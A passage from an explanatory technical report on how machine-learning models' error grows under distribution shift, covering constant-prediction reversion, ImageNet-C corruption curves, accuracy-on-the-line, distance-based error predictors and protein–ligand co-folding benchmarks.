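| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of photograph with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product pictures of household and office objects | Ordinary photographs, clip art and artworks |
| Two sets of ImageNet categories, one living and one non-living | New subtypes of the same categories |
| Skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
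| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The networks included image classifiers of two common designs and a language model, DistilBERT. Kang and colleagues used three losses: squared error, one for networks that predict both a number and its uncertainty, and the usual one for classification.

They measured the shift by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. For images, this classifier used features from a separate, pretrained network. Their OOD score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input comes from the test set. The score ranges from 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable to 1 when they are fully separate.

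As the OOD score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant answer across the datasets, losses and designs. In the networks that predicted their own uncertainty, that uncertainty increased with the shift, as expected if predictions were moving toward the constant answer. This is evidence against the explanation that the networks just produced smaller numbers for unfamiliar inputs.

A test set that contains only one common type of training image gets a high OOD score, even though the network may handle it well. Like other distances based on a classifier, the score also stops rising once the two sets are fully separate. Kang and colleagues kept only the Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident about their mistakes, so this selection may account for some of the drift on that dataset. The image datasets show the same pattern,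 however, so the general trend doesn't depend on the selection.

### Why the predictions drift

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the network's internal features. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training makes the weights respond strongly to the few directions in feature space that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input has more of its features in other directions, to which the weights respond only weakly. The signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

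The researchers checked this on rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, the features in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions to which the weights respond. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, so that only the constants remained, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw similar patterns in a larger ImageNet network and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features.

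Kang and colleagues also prove a partial version for simplified ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. After long training, each layer of such a network, if deep and wide, responds to little more than a single direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have little component along that direction in any layer, the final output is small. The theorem doesn't show that this condition holds, and they treat it as a hypothesis. A second result is that a bias in the last layer approximates the best constant answer if the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set. The bias depends only on those closest examples.

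### How the drift limits error

If the output no longer depends on the input, the network gives every input the same label. With ten equally common classes, that label is wrong 90% of the time, and moving the images further from the training data can't raise that rate. Classification error therefore flattens at the level of uninformed guessing. If 70% of the inputs belong to one class and the network always predicts that class, the error flattens at 30%.

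The drift toward a constant answer also limits error measures that have no upper bound. The usual classification loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A network that is confidently wrong and gives the correct class a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. With a constant answer that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. For numerical predictions, the average squared error levels off at the variance of the correct answers, as long as these have the same distribution in training and testing.

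Reverting to a constant is safe when unfamiliar inputs have familiar answers, as with a sketch of a dog, but not when the answers leave the range seen in training. If a network learns x² from inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the answers beyond those inputs are larger than any it saw in training. The best constant answer is 3, which gives an error of 97 at x = 10, compared with 49 for the straight-line continuation.

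The drift towards a constant answer doesn't determine the shape of the error curve before it flattens. Suppose the correct class's score starts 8 units above those of nine equal rivals, and the lead shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The probability of the correct class falls from 99.7% to 86%, 45%, 23% and 10%. The correct label still ranks first until the lead disappears, so the error rate stays at zero while confidence falls. Kang and colleagues plot the output's distance from the constant answer, not the error rate. Their results suggest a ceiling on classification error, but they can't show whether error rises towards it along a logistic curve, a saturating exponential or something else.

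The constant answer also depends on the loss, which gives designers some control over what a network does with unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues used a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label scores −3.5 points on average, so the best constant answer is to decline. On all four datasets tested, networks trained to predict these points declined more often as the shift increased. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined and scored much lower on strongly shifted data.

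### Inputs that push predictions the other way

Some shifts have the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has altered to increase the network's loss. These images had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the predictions were further from the constant answer and the internal features were larger in every layer, probably because the attack pushes the features into the directions that the weights amplify most. Such images can cause confident mistakes, so the ceiling on the loss no longer applies.

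The second exception occurred in a network that estimates ages from faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant answer when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. More noise led to higher age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They can't yet predict which shifts will cause a network to revert to the constant answer.

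## Image classifiers under graded shifts

Researchers have applied the same distortion to the same pictures at increasing strength and measured how an image classifier's error rises. The correct labels stay the same, so these experiments are a fairly clean case of covariate shift. Their main weakness is that the strength of a distortion usually has no natural unit.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each corruption has five levels of severity.

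For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five severity levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, from 2012. ResNet-50, from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of clean photographs, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and its error on corrupted ones averaged 77% of AlexNet's. But its error rose by about 5% more than AlexNet's between clean and corrupted images. Adding up the levels hides how error changes from one level to the next, so the errors at each level are more useful here.

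*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models and reported the share of accuracy the models lost at each level. The table converts these losses into error rates for three models. ResNet50 is the 2015 design with better training, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer design from 2020. EVA02-B/16 is a more recent CLIP model. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and this one trained on about two billion such pairs from the web.

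| Severity | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.0% | 19.7% | 27.4% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 25.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 31.3% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 59.9% | 63.5% |

ResNet50's error rises roughly linearly. Each step adds between 8 and 13 percentage points, while the ratio between successive errors falls from 1.66 to about 1.2. A fitted line is within about 2 points of every value, whereas a fitted exponential is off by 5 points on one of them.

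ViT-B/16's error growth looks more exponential. Its ratios stay between 1.16 and 1.30, while the added error grows from about 6 points in the first step to 14 in the last. An exponential fit comes within 2 points of every value, while a linear fit is off by 4 points at one of them. EVA02-B/16 is similar, with ratios between 1.14 and 1.22.

This is some of the better evidence that error grows exponentially in image classifiers, but it covers a short range. ViT-B/16's error grows less than fourfold between clean images and level 5, and at the fitted rate it would exceed 100% after three more levels.

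The severity levels are also labels the designers chose, not measured distances. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, reports that Gaussian noise visibly degrades a CLIP model's performance from level 3, while shot noise (the graininess of photographs taken in low light) does so only from level 4. The same level can therefore mean different amounts of damage. If the designers had made level 5 slightly milder, ViT-B/16's curve would have looked more like a straight line.

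*SwordBench* omits level 5 because the corruption at that level often hides the object, so even an ideal classifier would make mistakes. Some of the steep final step may therefore come from lost information rather than unfamiliarity.

### Finer scales

*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to apply shifts, such as more snow or a more cartoonish style, in continuously adjustable amounts. The table gives three classifiers' error rates, rounded to whole percentages.

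| Shift scale | CLIP ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 12% | 13% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 33% | 23% | 19% |

All three curves are nearly flat at first, then steepen. ConvNeXt-Tiny's error grows by a factor of about 1.1 between scales 0.5 and 1 and about 1.4 between scales 2 and 2.5, so it grows faster than exponentially over this range. A power law describes it better. The error added since the start is 1, 4, 8 and 15 points at scales 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, close to the cube of the scale (1, 3.4, 8 and 15.6). CLIP ViT-B/16 improves slightly before it gets worse. However, the scale is a generator setting, not a measured distance.

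Zimmerli and colleagues also covered photographs with a pattern of circles at four evenly spaced settings. They measured the share of previously correct predictions that became wrong.

| Mask setting | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-L | DINOv2-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.5% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| 80 | 83.7% | 29.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 110 | 97.7% | 55.0% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| 140 | 99.6% | 83.4% | 43.6% | 26.6% |

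The failure rate of DINOv2-L, a large network that learned its features from unlabelled images, grows nearly exponentially. It doubles twice and then grows by a factor of 1.8. On the same images, ResNet50's failure rate rises by 43 percentage points, then 14, then 2, as it nears its ceiling.

A likely explanation is that every model follows an S-shaped curve and the stronger models are still near the bottom of theirs. The curve isn't exactly logistic, because ViT-B/16's odds of failure rise by factors of 2.3, 2.9 and 4.1 instead of a constant factor.

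These distortions also barely change what a picture means to a person. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort masked photographs into ten classes, and even with the heaviest mask they were right more than 93% of the time. The same mask made ResNet50 misclassify 99.6% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, although the network had to choose among 1,000 classes rather than ten. If people's judgements define semantic distance, the masked photographs are close to the originals, yet the network fails on them. Graded corruptions therefore provide evidence about how error grows with visual distance, but little evidence about how it grows with semantic distance.

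### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) held the shift fixed and varied the model. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, both on the probit scale.

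For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a new set of images collected in a similar way. It accounted for 99.6% among 219 ImageNet models tested on a recreated ImageNet test set, and 98.4% among 162 satellite image classifiers tested on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved its point along the line but rarely off it.

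Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also moves each centre by β in a random direction Δ or its opposite. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(in-distribution accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖)

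The last term is the part of the random movement that affects the classifier. It is typically of order 1/√d in d dimensions, so when d is large it almost disappears and leaves a line with slope α/γ.

One of their simulations used α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which gives a slope of 0.7. An in-distribution accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1.151, which converts back to an accuracy of 87.5% under the shift. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

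| In-distribution error | Probit of accuracy | After multiplying by 0.7 | OOD error | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.842 | 0.589 | 27.8% | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 5.2% | 5.2 times |

The most accurate model has the lowest error after the shift but the largest proportional increase in error. An exponential law would need a different rate for each model, as in the earlier example with two bell curves.

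The line doesn't show how error grows with distance either, because each line describes a single shift. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy and the two clouds move closer together, so that α falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Its error rises from 5% to 9%, 16% and 26%, and each step adds more than the last. If the clouds instead spread out, so that γ grows from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, the error rises from 5% to 21%, 29% and 34%, and the first step adds the most. The models lie on a straight line at every step of both sequences.

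### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own finding. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection whose OOD images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (random guessing) to 95% on the new one. The shift was the same for every model, so no function of in-distribution accuracy and distance could predict such different results.

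The linear fit also depended on the type of noise. A line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models when the researchers added independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their theory predicts this difference, because the line depends on the shift changing the spread of the data equally in every direction.

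In other cases the line slopes downwards, so models that do better before the shift do worse after it. Damien Teney and colleagues reported such cases on real datasets in 2022, and argued that earlier studies could have missed them by testing too narrow a selection of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces some of them to a combination of noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer. A plausible mechanism is that a model uses the nuisance features to memorise wrong labels. This does little harm while those features keep their usual values, but causes errors when a shift changes them.

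In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for better warning signs than accuracy by measuring how a network arranges its training classes internally. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the features, and fitted a new final layer to recognise the 100 classes of a different dataset. Networks that represented each CIFAR-10 class in fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse on the new classes. The correlation between the number of effective dimensions and accuracy on the new dataset ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across five network designs.

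Chou and colleagues then took 20 published ImageNet designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights, and used their measurements to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets. These predictions were right 73% of the time. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance.

That result is a reason not to rely on in-distribution accuracy, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier lines. The new datasets have different classes and the final layer is retrained, so the experiment tests how reusable the features are, not how well a finished classifier performs under covariate shift. It also doesn't measure how far each dataset is from ImageNet.

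### Whether measured distance predicts error

Severity levels would matter less if researchers could measure the distance between two sets of images directly. In 2021, Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng tried this with the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set's embeddings by their mean μ and covariance Σ:

FD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

The first term compares the centres of the two sets, and the trace, Tr, compares their spreads. Deng and Zheng found that a classifier's accuracy fell fairly regularly as this distance increased, so they could use the distance to estimate its accuracy on a new set of unlabelled images.

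The relationship is less dependable across different kinds of corruption. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted versions of the dataset. Two test sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61% on the first and 47% on the second. When distance was measured by maximum mean discrepancy, accuracy was 67% at a distance of 87.63 and 48% at 88.35. Neither an exponential nor any other gradual curve of error against distance can fit such pairs closely.

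These distances fail because they count every change in the embeddings, including changes that the classifier ignores. Suppose cats and dogs form clouds with a standard deviation of 1, centred 2 units on either side of the classifier's boundary, so that the error is 2.3%. If every test image moves 1 unit parallel to the boundary, FD² is 1 and the error stays the same. If both clouds move 1 unit towards the boundary, the error rises to 16%, but FD² is only 0.68, lower than for the harmless shift, because the overall mean stays the same and only the spread shrinks.

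Xie and colleagues propose a score based on how well separated the classes remain. They group the test images by the network's own predictions, average the embeddings in each group, and measure each average's distance from the overall average. The score is the logarithm of the squared distances, weighted by group size. A linear fit to this score explained 97% of the variation in error on corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), compared with 85% for existing methods that need no further training.

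The score is a useful predictor, but it uses no training data, so it isn't a distance from the training distribution. It describes the damage a shift has done inside the network. This supports the view that error depends on what a shift does to the features a network uses, and that the size of the shift predicts error only roughly.

### When the training data come from the web

Most of these experiments date from when models were typically trained on ImageNet, whose 1.3 million training photographs include few sketches or badly corrupted images. Web-scale datasets contain many of both. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on such data, which already include blurred and heavily compressed pictures. EVA02-B/16's fairly gentle curve may therefore partly reflect training on similar images.

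Li and colleagues created six new types of distortion that they expected to be unfamiliar even to these models, and tested both the models and people on them. People had usually done better in earlier comparisons, but on the new distortions the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Large models can evidently handle some quite unusual images, so it seems implausible that error rises steeply with every departure from the training data.

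CLIP models allow a more direct test of distance, because researchers can remove training images and retrain the model. In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from the web dataset LAION until the remaining ones were no more similar to the images in several OOD test sets than ImageNet's training images are. The retrained model did worse on some test sets, but its overall performance remained high. Close neighbours in the training data therefore couldn't explain most of CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet.

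In 2024, the same group removed whole styles from the training data instead. They trained some models only on natural photographs and others only on renditions such as drawings and paintings, then tested each model on the style it hadn't seen. This time they concluded that having seen similar styles in training explained a significant part of CLIP's performance on supposedly OOD images.

The two experiments are compatible. The first removed the training sketches most like the test sketches but left plenty of others, and CLIP could apparently learn what it needed from those. The distance to the nearest training image thus seems to matter less than whether the training data cover the relevant kind of variation. Both experiments compare only a few training sets, so neither gives a curve of error against distance.

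### Direction and distance

Some of the largest differences in error occur between inputs at the same distance from the training distribution. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions is on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3.

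A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved random points along the inner sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss, and it found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A step of 0.18 along the sphere in a random direction leads to another random point, where the network almost never errs, but a step of the same length in the worst direction reaches an error from about half of all starting points. The error rate at this distance therefore depends on the direction of the step. The errors are on the sphere that the training data came from, so they are within the support of the training distribution.

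Gilmer and colleagues prove that some nearby errors are unavoidable in this task unless the network is perfect. If it errs on a share ε of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same probit function that straightens the lines of Miller and colleagues. With n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and 0.21 when it is one in a million. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance to them. The theorem applies to any model, because in high dimensions even a tiny share of a sphere's surface comes close to nearly every point on it.

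The direction of the shift also matters in the model behind accuracy on the line. The model assumes a random direction, and the linear trend can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction instead.

Real images don't follow the sphere's geometry exactly. A network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on MNIST digits misclassified 0.7% of test images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, but the average distance to the nearest error was 6.6, so a network with a similar error rate could in principle be much harder to attack. Training on adversarial images has increased the distance to the nearest error without reducing the ordinary error rate.

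## Protein and molecule models at measured distances from their training data

Models that predict how a drug molecule binds to a protein allow a sharper test of how error grows with distance than image classifiers do. Most of them train on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures measured by experiment, so anyone can check which structures a model could have trained on. Researchers can also calculate how similar a new structure is to those by comparing the proteins' sequences, the pockets where the molecules sit and the molecules' shapes. These comparisons don't use the model's embeddings, so researchers can choose the distance measure before looking at any errors.

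The best-studied examples are co-folding models. They predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein bound to a small molecule, called a ligand, from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure.

### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) introduced the Runs N' Poses benchmark in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they compared (AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1). Each model made 25 predictions per complex, and only its top-ranked prediction counted.

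A prediction counts as a success if the ligand's predicted atom positions are within 2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured ones, by root-mean-square distance, and if it scores above 0.8 on LDDT-PLI. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the prediction reproduces the distances between ligand and protein. About 8% of predictions met the first condition but not the second, typically because the ligand was in the right position but the pocket around it had the wrong shape.

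Škrinjar and colleagues compared each test complex with the training structures using

similarity = 100 × pocket coverage × SuCOS

Pocket coverage is the fraction of the amino acids around the test ligand that line up with those around the training ligand. SuCOS measures how much the two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features, from 0 to 1. A test complex's similarity is its highest score against any training complex. A coverage of 80% and a SuCOS of 0.5 give a similarity of 40, as do a coverage of 50% and a SuCOS of 0.8, so the same score can result from an unfamiliar ligand or an unfamiliar pocket.

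All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. The trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues counted each cluster of related complexes only once, and even when they used the best of a model's 25 predictions instead of the top-ranked one.

The dissimilar complexes don't seem to be harder in themselves. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a docking program, which places ligands using approximations to physical forces. Given the measured shape of each protein, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. *PoseX* (2025) reports a similar contrast. The errors of three physics-based programs had almost no correlation with the similarity between test and training pockets (from −0.009 to 0.010), but those of DynamicBind, a neural network, had a correlation of −0.576 when it placed ligands in protein structures measured with other ligands.

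More training data brought test complexes closer to the training set without making the models much better at a given distance. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 PDB entries. More of the later test complexes then had close relatives in the training data, but Boltz-2 did not seem to do better than Boltz-1 on complexes without close relatives.

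### How straight the decline is

In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, the chemist Pat Walters calls the decline in success "almost linear". Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* describes it the same way, with success falling to about 20% in the group least similar to the training data.

Škrinjar and colleagues present the success rates as graphs with 95% intervals. How well such graphs can distinguish a line from other curves depends on how many complexes each bin contains. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* lists the bin sizes for 2,073 complexes, leaving out ligands with many close relatives in the training data. Suppose the true success rate falls in a straight line from 85% in the most similar bin to 20% in the least similar, which is roughly what Walters and Apheris describe. The percentages in the table are all calculated from that assumption, not measured. They show the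 line with its 95% sampling margin, followed by the best fits of three rival curves.

| Similarity | Complexes | Straight line | Logistic | Exponential decay of success | Exponential growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 477 | 85 ± 3% | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| 70–80 | 328 | 73 ± 5% | 74% | 71% | 73% |
| 60–70 | 364 | 65 ± 5% | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| 50–60 | 301 | 57 ± 6% | 57% | 54% | 61% |
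| 40–50 | 272 | 48 ± 6% | 48% | 48% | 53% |
| 30–40 | 149 | 40 ± 8% | 39% | 42% | 44% |
| 20–30 | 106 | 32 ± 9% | 30% | 36% | 32% |
| 0–20 | 76 | 20 ± 9% | 19% | 30% | 11% |

The logistic curve is within the margin in every bin, so a benchmark of this size can't distinguish it from a straight line. Exponential decay of success is slightly outside the margin, and only in the least similar bin. Exponential growth of error fits worst and is outside the margin at both ends of the similarity range.

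These margins are also too narrow, because they treat every complex as independent. Škrinjar and colleagues sorted the complexes into 1,017 clusters, the largest of which contains 171 structures of a single coronavirus protein. If each cluster counted as one observation, the margins would be about 1.4 times as wide. Exponential decay of success would then fit every bin, and exponential growth of error would fit all but the bin most similar to the training data. The almost linear decline is therefore modest evidence against exponential growth of error and hardly any evidence against exponential decay of success.

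The decline became more linear when Škrinjar and colleagues removed ligands with at least 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use. These common ligands accounted for most of the successes in the least similar bins.

The choice of scale matters too. Because similarity is a product of two fractions, its negative logarithm is a natural distance, with one term for the pocket and one for the ligand that simply add up. On the straight line in the table, the success rate is about 12% plus 0.81 times the similarity. If d = −ln(similarity/100), the same line becomes

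success = 12% + 81% × exp(−d)

which is an exponential decay towards a floor of 12%. Both scales are defensible, and Škrinjar and colleagues chose theirs to detect overlap with the training data, not to establish a law.

### Exceptions at both ends of the scale

Similarity to the training data predicts success only roughly. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same benchmark. Similarity separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77. A score for how closely a model's 25 predictions agreed with one another reached 0.87, and it requires no knowledge of the training data.

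One complex had a similarity of only 4.6, yet every model got all 25 predictions right. Another had a similarity of 90.2, but four of the six models that attempted it got none right.

Broster and colleagues also found that on about three-quarters of complexes, a model's 25 predictions were either all correct or all incorrect. A 50% success rate in a bin therefore mostly means that the model reliably solves half of the complexes and reliably fails on the rest. The smooth decline reflects a falling share of complexes that the model solves, and doesn't show that predictions for any one complex would gradually get worse as the training data became less similar to it.

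Models can fail even on structures they have probably trained on. Walters describes a study by Eva Nittinger and colleagues of 16 proteins, each with one ligand in its main pocket and another in a secondary, or allosteric, site. When Walters repeated the study with the model Boltz-1, it placed most of the main-pocket ligands roughly correctly, but most of the allosteric ones were more than 10 Å off. The PDB had included all of these structures since before 2021, so their distance from the training data was probably zero. Walters suggests that the many examples of ligands in main pockets may outweigh the few in allosteric sites. If so, error depends on how many training examples support each answer, as well as on the distance to the nearest example.

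A small change to the input can also change the correct answer abruptly. Walters reports that Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids closest to the ligand in three proteins, in one version with bulky ones that crowd the pocket. AlphaFold3 still placed the ligands within 2.3 Å of their original positions, although the altered pockets had lost the contacts that held them. Three proteins are too few to give an error rate, but the result illustrates the general problem that distance from the training data doesn't measure how quickly the correct answer changes as inputs move away from that data.

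Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that co-folding models largely memorise the positions of ligands. Some of their evidence comes from a simple method that copies the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and then adjusts it. For familiar complexes, this method did nearly as well as AlphaFold3, especially when they ignored LDDT-PLI. However, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that the benchmark compares the training data with the correct position of each ligand, not with the positions the models predict. We would expect copying to make success fall with distance, but such a fall doesn't prove that the wrong predictions are copies.

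Using the correct position also means that nobody can calculate the similarity of a new complex before measuring its structure, so a chemist can't use an error curve based on that similarity to tell in advance whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong.

### Newer models on the least similar complexes

Newer models have raised success rates, but most still do much worse on unfamiliar complexes. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters finds that success rates fall considerably on such complexes in the technical reports for two of these models, Genesis Molecular AI's Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, even when the best of five predictions counts.

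*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested several models on 90 ligands with similarities of 20 or less. AlphaFold3 succeeded on 26 ligands (28.9%), ESMFold2 on 25 (27.8%) and Protenix on 19 (21.1%). With so few ligands, the ranking could easily be due to chance. The paper's own method, which combines the internal representations of several models, raised Protenix to 25.6% and ESMFold2 to 28.9%, no higher than AlphaFold3 alone.

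IsoDDE, a proprietary system from the drug company Isomorphic Labs (2026), appears to be an exception. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, the company's technical report gives IsoDDE a success rate of 50% in the 0–20 bin, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold3. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the company reported the figures itself and has released few details about how IsoDDE works or what data it was trained on.

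If these results are right, the rate of decline depends on the model rather than the task. If AlphaFold3's success rate starts near 85% on the complexes most similar to its training data, it falls by roughly 60 percentage points on the least similar. IsoDDE's falls by at most 50 points, even if it starts at 100%.

### Unfamiliar ligands on a familiar protein

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, found no such decline when they studied one protein, Mac1, which is part of a coronavirus protein and a target for antiviral drugs. They had measured the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1 but hadn't published them, so the models couldn't have trained on them. They used the 489 clearest structures and counted a prediction as correct if it placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position.

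AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from Runs N' Poses, because Kim and colleagues didn't require a minimum LDDT-PLI.

For each ligand, they also found the most similar one in the training data by Tanimoto coefficient. This is the number of chemical fragments that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Most of the coefficients were near 0.35 or 0.2, and two unrelated molecules typically have a coefficient of about 0.25. AlphaFold3's error did not correlate meaningfully with this similarity, or with the size of the largest substructure shared by the ligand and its closest match.

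The familiar protein probably explains much of this. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoff. The new ligands bind in the same site and often make the same contacts, and nearly all of them belong to four chemical families. Two molecules can share few fragments and still place a similar ring in the same spot. Kim and colleagues compared only chemical structures, so many of the ligands they counted as unfamiliar might score as familiar under SuCOS, which takes position in the pocket into account.

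However, a familiar protein isn't enough for accurate predictions. In Runs N' Poses, once similarity reaches 30 to 40, the protein shares more than 60% of its sequence with its closest training match, on average. The models usually find the right pocket too, and fail mainly at placing an unfamiliar ligand in it. Mac1, by contrast, had hundreds of earlier ligands in the same pocket. Chemical distance may matter little when the training data include many different ligands in a pocket, but much more when they include only a few. A single number that combines protein and chemical distance would hide this difference.

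Two of the Mac1 results complicate that explanation. Boltz-2 had the latest training data, and possibly more Mac1 structures to learn from, but it did worse than the other two co-folding models. The models also did poorly when a ligand changed the protein's shape. AlphaFold3 predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of Mac1 swings open and only 4 of the 19 in which the protein's backbone twists, though it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong.

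### Mutations and train–test overlap

A protein variant's distance from the training data can be measured by counting mutations. In 2024, Chase Freschlin and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict how strongly variants of a small protein, GB1, bind to antibodies. Almost all of the training variants had one or two mutations. The researchers then used the networks to design variants with many more, and tested thousands of them in the laboratory. Simpler networks were best at designing strong binders close to the training data. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a sequence, could design proteins much further from that data that still folded but no longer bound to antibodies.

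Mutation curves reflect the fragility of proteins as well as a network's errors. If a protein had an 80% chance of still working after each random mutation, only 11% of variants with ten mutations would work. The success rate of designs could then fall exponentially even if the network's predictions were equally accurate at every distance. Comparing predicted and measured binding for each variant avoids this problem.

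Yasha Ektefaie and colleagues proposed a more general method, SPECTRA, in the same year. The researcher defines what makes two samples similar and divides a dataset into training and test sets many times, with less overlap each time. Retraining the model on each division gives a curve of performance against overlap. Across 18 molecular datasets, performance consistently fell as overlap decreased, but how much it fell depended on the model and the task. SPECTRA summarises each curve by the area under it. The area is useful for ranking models, but it can be the same for a straight decline and a sudden collapse.

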